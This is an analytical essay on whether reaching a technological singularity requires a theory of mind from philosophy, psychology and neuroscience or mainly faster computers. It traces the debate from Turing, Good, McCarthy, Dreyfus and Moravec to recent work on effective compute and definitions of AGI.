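# Does the singularity require advances in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, or only better computers?

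## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people improve technology, including themselves, faster than people can follow or control. People have disagreed about what it would require for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. Many writers who expect it point to the growth of computing power. Critics reply that faster computers will not produce such machines until philosophy, psychology and neuroscience explain what a mind is and how it works.

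In August 2016, Engadget published a plain version of the critics' case, *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence*. The writer expected computers to keep improving quickly, but judged neuroscience, psychology and philosophy to be "universes away from even landing on technology's planet". On this view, building a more powerful computer does not advance philosophical understanding, and mapping the brain more accurately is not enough to understand the mind. The writer cited two psychologists, Michael Ramsay and Cecil Reynolds, who list several competing definitions of intelligence and concede that its causes remain poorly understood after a century of research. The writer argued that people must understand a thing before they can imitate it, and therefore predicted that the singularity would come later than Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea, expects,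 but did not call it impossible.

In August 2026, the physicist Janna Levin raised the same worry on *The Joy of Why*, Quanta Magazine's podcast. She said that people are excited about artificial minds while they understand very little of the human one, and that "we're trying to skip a step".

### Four claims in one

The Engadget position sounds like a single thesis, but it has at least four parts, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

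1. The singularity takes better software as well as faster hardware.
2. Nobody can produce that software without a prior theory of how minds work.
3. The theory has to come from philosophy, psychology and neuroscience.
4. Those fields advance too slowly to deliver it on the schedule that forecasters such as Kurzweil give.

Hardly anyone disputes that the singularity would need better software, so an argument that only shows hardware to be insufficient opposes a view almost no one holds. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took the prospect of a singularity seriously but named software as the biggest bottleneck and added that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil himself said in 2006 that powerful hardware would not be enough, in a remark the Engadget writer quotes.

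The main disagreement is over whether a theory of mind must come first, which this report calls the "theory requirement". The Engadget writer relied on Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote in 2011 that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Allen's full argument was less absolute than that sentence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, but only the first needs a theory of mind by definition, and someone might complete one of the others without it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that duplication could work this way because scanning technology lets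 people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen's answer, in the reconstruction, is that a good scan is not enough, because the modeller must also know how the scanned parts behave. That seems right, though knowing how neurons behave is much less than having a theory of mind. If any route works without such a theory, the theory requirement is false, and it matters much less which disciplines progress slowly.

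Even if builders do need a theory, it could come from outside philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, for instance from mathematics or computer science, and slow progress in philosophy would then not delay them. The three fields are also not interchangeable. Allen asked for a scientific understanding of cognition, which points to psychology and neuroscience. The Engadget writer included philosophy, arguing that defining intelligence and consciousness is "still more philosophy than neuroscience".

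AI Impacts made a fair complaint about Allen's version of the argument about the pace of those fields. Slow progress and a long way to go don't show that a field will miss a particular date, unless someone can measure both the speed and the distance. Engadget's evidence has the same weakness, because a lack of agreed definitions is a sign of confusion but doesn't show how fast a field is moving. Pace also bears only on timing. The singularity could still require advances in these fields even if they came quickly.

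### What "need" and "understand" can mean

AI researchers often borrow from the study of the mind, but a discipline can help them without being necessary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws on decades of psychology and neuroscience to list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing AI systems on each faculty and comparing their scores with those of a sample of adults. The list covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Psychology here gives the company a better way to measure AI systems, but engineers could have built the systems without it.

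Understanding can also come after the machine is built. For Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard interviewed two researchers at Anthropic whose job is to find out what happens inside the company's chatbot, Claude. By his summary, they don't really know. Anthropic built the system first and is studying it now, so what it learns from this work cannot have been a precondition for building it. In Noema's *AI Is Evolving*, two Google researchers expect a loop in which advances in AI force people to rethink what intelligence is, and the new insight then helps them build better AI. A critic can accept all this and still hold that the loop will stop short of human-level machines, but that is a weaker claim than "understanding must come first".

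Performing like a mind is different from being conscious. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that large AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but denies that their apparent grasp of language shows that they understand it as humans do. These claims are compatible because the medals reflect performance, whatever the system experiences. Chalmers also separates performance from consciousness by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argues that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The Engadget writer confused performance with consciousness, and so treated doubts about machine consciousness as doubts about the singularity.

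Whether people need philosophy to get a good outcome from such machines is a different question from whether they need it to build them.

### Singularity, transformative AI and AGI

Chalmers found three uses of the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. What he calls the core sense lies between these. It is the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. The definition at the head of this section is close to Good's, but public statements often aren't. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described one continuous curve with no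 single tipping point, which fits the loose sense better.

The strict sense rests on a simple sum. Suppose that machine researchers of human ability need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

If physics allowed it, infinitely many doublings in speed would fit into four years. Once it has begun, this "speed explosion" needs only faster hardware. But Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and the doublings start only when a machine of human ability already exists. The intelligence explosion also needs a first machine, one that is good at designing machines. So the theory requirement is mainly a claim about reaching that first machine. Once such machines exist, they could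 work on psychology themselves.

"Transformative AI" is a different threshold, meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) coined this use of the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His more detailed definition gives three ways to qualify. AI systems might be able to do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They might be able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might itself be the main driver of the transition.

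Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI took it to mean a much smaller change than intended. To correct this, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as "comparable".

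Under Karnofsky's definition, a transformative system need not have consciousness or emotions, and it may lack many human abilities. This makes the theory requirement harder to defend. Copying the human mind plausibly requires understanding it, but automating chemistry is much less likely to require that understanding.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people can do, falls between these two ideas. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind to "most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them using a psychological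 theory that divides cognition into ten domains. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that one system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Its example is a research team's claim in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Most people agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. A claim that AGI does or does not need a theory of mind therefore means little unless its author specifies which definition of AGI they are using.

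### How computation and ideas trade against each other

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For the training of a language model there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

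Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, and its unit is saved compute. In the convention of Ho and colleagues, one method is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The name may mislead a little: Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain could come from better training data and not from better algorithms. Either way, the convention lets researchers put hardware and ideas into one formula:

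effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory gets 10 times the hardware and finds methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 30 times, which means it can do what the old methods would have done on 30 times the hardware. A laboratory that missed the better methods could make up for it by tripling its hardware again. This is what it means to substitute computation for understanding. Methods have been getting several times more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's reading of some very uncertain estimates.

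The formula is a simplification that leaves out some things that matter here. An early definition of effective compute, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), compares the compute needed to train a model in 2018 with the compute needed to enlarge the models of 2012 until they matched it. For the most demanding capabilities, the enlargement is hypothetical, and the comparison assumes that the older models would eventually have matched the newer one. Efficiency is also not a fixed multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, so that particular idea helped more when more compute was available. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges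 that effective compute does not distinguish between reaching an existing capability with less compute and reaching a new one.

That last limitation is the important one for this dispute. The formula covers the cases in which computation can replace ideas, at some rate of exchange. The theory requirement asserts a case in which it cannot. The equation from which Ho and colleagues start helps to show what such a case would look like. It gives a language model's prediction error, L, as

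L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants. As the model and its training text grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but the error never falls below E. In their use E stands for the part of the text that no model could predict. A defender of the theory requirement has to believe in a second floor, one that belongs to the methods: systems that people build without a theory of mind would level off below human ability, however much hardware they ran on. There is also a position in between, on which the missing idea does have a price in FLOP and the price is more than anyone can pay.

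## The founders of AI expected to need a theory of thought (1950 to 1980)

The people who first wrote about building intelligent machines mostly expected engineers to supply enough computing power, and thought the hard part was working out what thinking consists of. But each of the founding texts discussed below also describes a way to build such a machine without the full theory.

### Turing's child machine

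Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed testing machines with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the problem of building a good player was "mainly one of programming". Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and supposed that most of the space held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ digits (about half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*), at least against a blind opponent. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ digits. He was even less concerned about speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster.

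His storage figure now looks low. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 4 × 10⁹ binary digits even when each parameter is stored in only four. But this is what current methods use, and a better method might need less.

Turing also estimated the labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if they never had to throw anything away. The sum comes out close to his storage figure:

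60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

He estimated the work of filling the machine's whole memory by hand, but not the work of finding out what to write there, for which programmers would need a theory of the adult mind.

Turing wanted a quicker method anyway. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "lots of blank sheets" and so little mechanism that it would be easy to program.

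Turing didn't expect to derive the child program from a theory either. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose the next change deliberately. It therefore helps to understand why a particular design learns badly, but that is much less than a theory of mind.

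Turing suggested teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing saw that these signals carry little information, at most one bit each, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

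Turing's child machine already avoids the need for a theory of thought. He wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the pupil. The builder needs a program that can learn, a way to judge the results and the patience for many trials, but does not need to know how an adult thinks. The plan depends on little of the mind being inborn. If children are born with a great deal of specialised mechanism, the experimenter must either understand it or search much longer for a substitute. Turing hoped that the inborn part was small, and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

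### Good's theory of memory and meaning

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good drafted in 1963 and amended in 1964, is the founding text of the intelligence explosion. In its second sentence, he wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires people to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". This is a weaker requirement than a complete theory, and Good spent much of the paper trying to provide some of that understanding.

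His starting point was the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had suggested that the brain represents things by "cell assemblies", large groups of neurons that act together. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. His account of thought and memory goes roughly like this:

1. An assembly becomes active for up to about half a second. While active, it damps down the rest of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so only one assembly dominates at a time. An assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase.
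2. The assembly tires and breaks up, but some of its subassemblies, whose neurons have denser connections with one another, stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds.
3. These leftovers, together with the latest input from the senses and the person's frame of mind, determine which assembly fires next. The association between two ideas lies largely in the subassemblies that they share.
4. Long-term memory lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons. A connection that helps to fire a neuron has a small chance of becoming stronger, and an idle connection has a small chance of becoming weaker.

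Good's best illustration is reciting π from memory, which the mathematician A. C. Aitken could do to several hundred places. Suppose Aitken's brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The current digit alone doesn't determine the next one, because a 6 is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he has memorised, the last six digits are always enough. For example, 5 follows 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Subassemblies die away at different rates, so those still active at any moment record which digits came recently and in what order. This record determines that 5 comes next.

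He treated meaning in the same way, as what a statement leaves behind in the listener. Let A be any assembly that might fire next, H the sequence of assemblies that has just fired, and G the listener's frame of mind. As a first approximation, the meaning of a statement s is the set of values, for every A, H and G, of

log [ P(A | H, G, told that s is true) / P(A | H, G, told that s is false) ]

For example, if hearing "it is raining" makes the thought of an umbrella four times as probable as hearing "it is not raining" does, the entry for the umbrella is log 4. Good considered comparing the probability after hearing s with the probability after hearing nothing about s, but rejected this as a measure of meaning because the result would depend on how strongly the listener already believed s. His definition makes no use of consciousness and needs only probabilities of later brain activity, which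 a machine could have too.

Good argued that engineers should care about meaning because storing meanings takes less space than storing wordings. People remember what a passage meant long after they have forgotten its wording. Suppose that each proposition can be worded in 100 ways, and that a mind has to store N associations between pairs of propositions. A system that stored meanings would need only N associations, while one that stored wordings would need 10,000N, because it would have to store each association for all 100 × 100 pairs of wordings. Good said that the 100 was a pure guess, but even with 10 wordings per proposition, storing meanings would cut the number of associations by a factor of 100.

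I. J. Good thought designers would not have to solve the whole problem of meaning first, because an artificial neural network might learn semantics from rewards and punishments, much as a child does. The designers would still have to choose the network's parameters well and connect it properly to its inputs and outputs.

Good had separate reasons to expect "vast artificial neural circuitry". A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and a conventional computer would have to search and compare long lists of associations one after another, while the brain searches in parallel. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of parts working at once.

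One passage in the paper comes close to the modern idea of effective compute. Good supposed that people can trade "money and complication" for ingenuity in design. He wrote that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might become ultraintelligent through education, and that a much more carelessly designed one with 10¹³ components might do equally well. He offered these figures only as an example, but they imply that good design reduces the number of components needed by a factor of 10,000.

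Good also gave a case in which more hardware could not make up for a flawed theory. Hebb's original theory had no inhibition, meaning no way for active neurons to suppress others. The psychologist Peter Milner pointed out that activity would then spread until one assembly filled the whole cortex. Extra neurons would not fix this, because the flaw is in the method. An experimenter might still discover such a flaw by building a small network and watching it saturate. Good wanted theory partly because experiments were expensive, and he warned that without advances in theory the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". Theory is then a way to reduce the experiments needed, though perhaps an indispensable one if there would otherwise be too many to run.

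I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't show whether theory, hardware or money was lacking.

### Why a program needs a view of knowledge

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted programs that reason from explicit statements about the world. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) argued that anyone who designs a program to act intelligently must make "commitments about what knowledge is and how it is obtained". The program has to predict the results of its actions, so it needs a representation of the world. Its designer, even one who has never read any philosophy, must decide what that representation can express, such as causes, abilities, other people's knowledge and the program's own ignorance.

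McCarthy and Hayes asked for representations that can express the facts people actually have, because a representation can be true and still fail to do this. The world may well consist of particles acting on one another, but nobody can state "John is at home" as a fact about particles.

They did not propose to wait for philosophers, who they said had failed to agree in 2,500 years. Writing a program requires the designer to assume that the physical world exists, that the senses give information about it, and that common sense is approximately right, and these assumptions rule out most philosophy as irrelevant. So they thought that AI needed philosophical work but did not have to move at the pace of academic philosophy. The Engadget writer did not distinguish between these two claims.

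Their best-known difficulty, the frame problem, came out of a small example about a telephone call. Call the two people Ann and Bob, and call the starting situation s₀. The program has these premises:

- In s₀, Ann has a telephone and a telephone book that lists Bob, and Bob is at home.
- If Ann looks up Bob's number in the book, she will then know it.
- If Ann has a telephone and Bob is at home, then dialling his number puts them in conversation.

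The plan is to look up the number in a telephone book and then dial it. Looking it up produces a new situation, s₁, in which Ann knows the number. To use the rule about dialling, the program must now prove that in s₁ Ann still has a telephone and Bob is still at home. But the premises state these facts only for s₀ and don't imply that looking up a number leaves them unchanged, so the program can't complete the proof.

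McCarthy and Hayes could repair it by adding a statement that looking up a number does not change these facts. But for n actions and m changeable facts, a designer might have to write m × n such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000 statements, nearly all about facts that an action does not change. They suggested listing only what each action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same.

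Exceptions caused a further problem. Someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the telephone system may be out of order, or Bob may suddenly fall ill. The designer can exclude each of these, but can always think of another. McCarthy and Hayes hoped to write rules about what "normally" happens and let the program withdraw a conclusion when it detected an exception, though they warned that these ideas were very tentative.

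The frame problem is good evidence that faster computers cannot make up for some missing ideas. A faster computer would search for the proof more quickly, but it would not supply the missing premise. However, the problem arises in this form only for programs that reason from statements their designers wrote down. It shows what builders of those programs need to know about common sense, but not whether builders of other programs need to know it too.

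McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged one way that might produce artificial intelligence without understanding it or solving the philosophical problems: simulating natural selection and letting intelligent programs evolve. They preferred to work through understanding because they expected that to succeed sooner, and because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control".

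Early experiments gave them reason to doubt that intelligent programs could be evolved without a theory of thought. R. M. Friedberg had tried to evolve programs by random mutation. McCarthy and Hayes objected that a small improvement in behaviour often has no corresponding small change in the program, so the search cannot proceed by small steps. Lawrence Fogel had evolved machines with fewer than ten internal states to predict simple sequences. McCarthy and Hayes thought these machines were far too small to lead to anything interesting.

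They also rejected the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict a sequence from its past. They argued that a person following a football match predicts that a tired team will start to fumble, not every movement of light and shadow. A machine that learned from raw experience would first have to find the right way to encode it, which they thought was harder than predicting. This objection now looks weak, because language models learn by predicting text, as later sections describe. But it helps explain why text was a good place to start. People who write about a football match have already done much of the encoding, since they write more about tired teams than about light and shadow.

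McCarthy kept his view for decades. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) wrote that a robot with human-level intelligence needs a general world view in which to organise facts, so AI needs ideas that only philosophers had studied until then. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that his opinion was that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". The roboticist Hans Moravec had been arguing against this view since 1976.

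The success of large machines cannot refute McCarthy's claim, because the claim is about the best possible program, and a much more economical one may always remain undiscovered. McCarthy did not accept such successes as evidence against him either. He wrote that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he took the amount of computation they needed as proof that their designers did not understand how to play chess efficiently. He may have been right about the designers, but their programs still won games at that level. He was describing what an elegant solution would need, and in his own example people got the result without one. For the singularity, it is enough that a machine can do the work at a price someone will pay.

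### Dreyfus against the whole programme

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the kind of theory McCarthy wanted did not exist. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate its AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. He concluded that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence itself.

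In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programs for digital computers lack three abilities that people use when they think. People have "fringe consciousness", a background awareness of what they are not attending to. They can tell the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones. They also tolerate ambiguity, so they can deal with an unclear remark without first making it exact. Dreyfus distinguished four types of intelligent activity and held that only two did not require these abilities. He argued that significant progress on the other two would require a different sort of computer, for which the only existing model was the brain. He thought early successes had misled researchers because they believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that a method that worked on simple tasks would extend to all of them.

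Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), traced this optimism to four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons acting as something like on-off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works like a digital computer that manipulates symbols.
- **Epistemological:** whatever the mind is like inside, a program can capture human thought in formal rules.
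- **Ontological:** what people know about the world comes in separate, definite and explicit pieces.

The wording of the last three follows *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science*, a later paper on his argument. Dreyfus thought AI had taken much of this from philosophy. Researchers who accepted the psychological and epistemological assumptions had to explain intelligence without mentioning the body. Dreyfus wrote that they were following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, of seeing the body as an obstacle to reason.

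The ontological assumption best shows why Dreyfus expected failure. If everyday knowledge consists of explicit facts, a program with enough of them will eventually have common sense. Otherwise, each fact needs further facts about when it applies, and those need more, without end. The exceptions to the telephone call follow this pattern. McCarthy and Hayes saw it too, but they took it as a reason to look for a better formalism. On Dreyfus's view, they were trying to write down knowledge that people do not hold as explicit facts.

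AI researchers replied sharply. Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, charged Dreyfus with treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none exists. This is a fair complaint about the strongest version of Dreyfus's claim. Turing had also prepared an answer fifteen years before the RAND report. He distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at red lights, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a person's body. Even if people have no complete set of rules of conduct, they may still obey complete laws of behaviour, and a machine could then behave as they do. Such laws can be very hard to find. Turing had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

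Not all the founders thought that theory had to come first. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, wanted to build intelligent machines without any prejudice in favour of simple, biological or humanlike designs. He thought researchers might need experience with working systems, even ones put together from ad hoc mechanisms, before they could design more economical ones. The New York Review of Books quoted this passage from Dreyfus's book in its review.

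Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, and the best evidence comes from McCarthy, who had every reason to resist that conclusion. In 2007, McCarthy described common sense as the area in which AI was furthest from human level, although people had worked on it since the 1950s. Programs could understand language only in very limited domains. He gave the example of MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that diagnosed blood infections. Within its limits, MYCIN did better than medical students and practising doctors, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death. Such programs were useful only if their users had common sense.

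Chess was the exception, because programs that lacked mechanisms human players rely on still beat most people by examining enormous numbers of positions. Even if Dreyfus was right about how people think, he could be wrong about what a machine needs, because it may reach the same result by another method.

Dreyfus's argument applies much less well to learning systems. Nobody writes down the rules by which such a system recognises a face or continues a sentence, so its builders need not assume that human knowledge comes in explicit pieces, or that formal rules can capture it. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a reassessment of Dreyfus, report that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, has solved image and text tasks at human level. The design of these networks was partly inspired by the brain, as Dreyfus expected of any machine that got that far. But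 they run on digital computers, and he had said that progress would need an entirely different sort of machine. McCarthy doubted this distinction because programmers can make a digital computer simulate any other kind of machine.

The role of the body is harder to judge. If a system without a body performs at human level on text tasks, that is evidence that those tasks do not require one. It is much weaker evidence about folding laundry or repairing a pipe, where Dreyfus's emphasis on bodily skill is more convincing.

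## The argument that computing power sets the pace (1976 to 1998)

Hans Moravec, who studied under McCarthy at Stanford, came to the opposite view of hardware. In the early 1970s he was writing stereoscopic vision programs, which judge distance by comparing two images. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow even for this task. He concluded that it was even further from being able to do the work of a whole nervous system.

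### Power first, theory later

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared the development of AI with that of flight. He argued that inventors with weak engines struggled, whereas "with enough power anything will fly", and that engineers learned the most about lift and turbulence once they had poor aeroplanes to experiment with. He wanted AI to develop the same way. Researchers with fast machines could run clumsy programs, compare them by experiment and improve them, and much of the theory would come afterwards.

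He complained that influential people in the field treated AI like theoretical physics, as though someone had to discover the laws of intelligence before anyone could build an intelligent machine. He called this attitude, which is close to the theory requirement, "unfounded and harmful". He thought AI would also need many small improvements and some new ideas, in addition to computing power.

To estimate how much computing power was missing, Moravec treated each neuron as a switch that can change about a thousand times a second. Forty billion neurons could therefore make at most 40 × 10¹² changes a second. On the same scale, he put the PDP-10's maximum at 27 × 10⁶, about a million times less.

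Moravec estimated that $1,000 would buy the parts for a machine almost as fast as the PDP-10, so $1 million would buy the parts for a thousand such machines. If prices fell a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, the same $1 million would buy enough parts for a million machines by 1986, enough to match a person. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the computing power.

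Prices did not fall like that. By Moravec's own later figures, a low-end personal computer in 1990 cost $1,000 and was about as fast as the PDP-10, so $1 million still bought only about a thousand of them. The comparison is inexact, because the 1976 price was for parts bought in bulk and the 1990 price was for a complete computer. Nobody could buy a machine with the power of a brain for $1 million in 1986, so nobody could test whether one would become intelligent.

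### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec stopped counting switches and started from a part of the brain whose function people understood. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the best-known version of the estimate. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends about a million nerve fibres to the rest of the brain. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to make one such detection. To match the retina, a computer must therefore run

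1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. So the whole brain needs

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The weak part of Moravec's estimate is the multiplication by 100,000. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre would make the brain only 30,000 times as large as the retina, so the result depends heavily on a size he gave loosely. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got a tenth of the later figure. He took some support from the chess machine Deep Blue, which matched the world champion with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power, but the match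 supports his estimate only if a champion's brain plays chess at about a thirtieth of full efficiency.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is a poor sample. It is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 or 100 times too small, but this looks like a slip, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller estimate. His rival estimate started from the cortex:

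1. The cortex has about 30 billion neurons, in columns of about 100, which makes roughly 10⁸ columns.
2. Each column connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 0.01 = 10¹⁴ links.
3. About 100 signals a second pass along each link, or 10¹⁶ signals a second in all.
4. If a computer needs one instruction per signal, it must run 10¹⁶ instructions a second, which is 10¹⁰ MIPS.

This is a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals measures how hard the brain works, not what it achieves, since the same result may take very different amounts of switching. He also thought volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size.

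He admitted that the retina is untypical and that his figure could be wrong in either direction. The retina has to be thin enough to see through. His figure would be too high if this constraint led evolution to pack more computing into the retina than into other tissue, and too low if it ruled out better designs.

The disagreement affects the date less than it seems to. Moravec believed that computers were doubling in power every year, and at that pace a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

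The figure of 100 instructions per detection matters more to the question of whether theory is required. Programmers could write such efficient edge detectors because they knew what an edge detector has to do. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. It is enough only for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does, and nobody had such programs for most of the brain. So 10¹⁴ instructions a second would be enough to do the brain's work only if somebody had the right program.

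Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the commentary, showed how much work this leaves to programmers. He guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power on problems other than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming. Moravec expected people to find the programs by trial and error, as evolution had.

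### Thirty years at one MIPS

If computing power matters this much, its growth after 1960 should have brought far more progress in AI than it did. Moravec answered that AI researchers had benefited from almost none of that growth. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the computers that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS, which he considered barely the power of an insect.

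Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed most of this to money. The machines that AI researchers could afford cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Each time, they got roughly the same speed for a tenth of the price. Many more research groups were also sharing the funding. He blamed habit too, because many researchers still believed that the early machines should have been fast enough.

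After 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, and the speed of their machines rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print and transcribe speech, and robots drove across country. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so it would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

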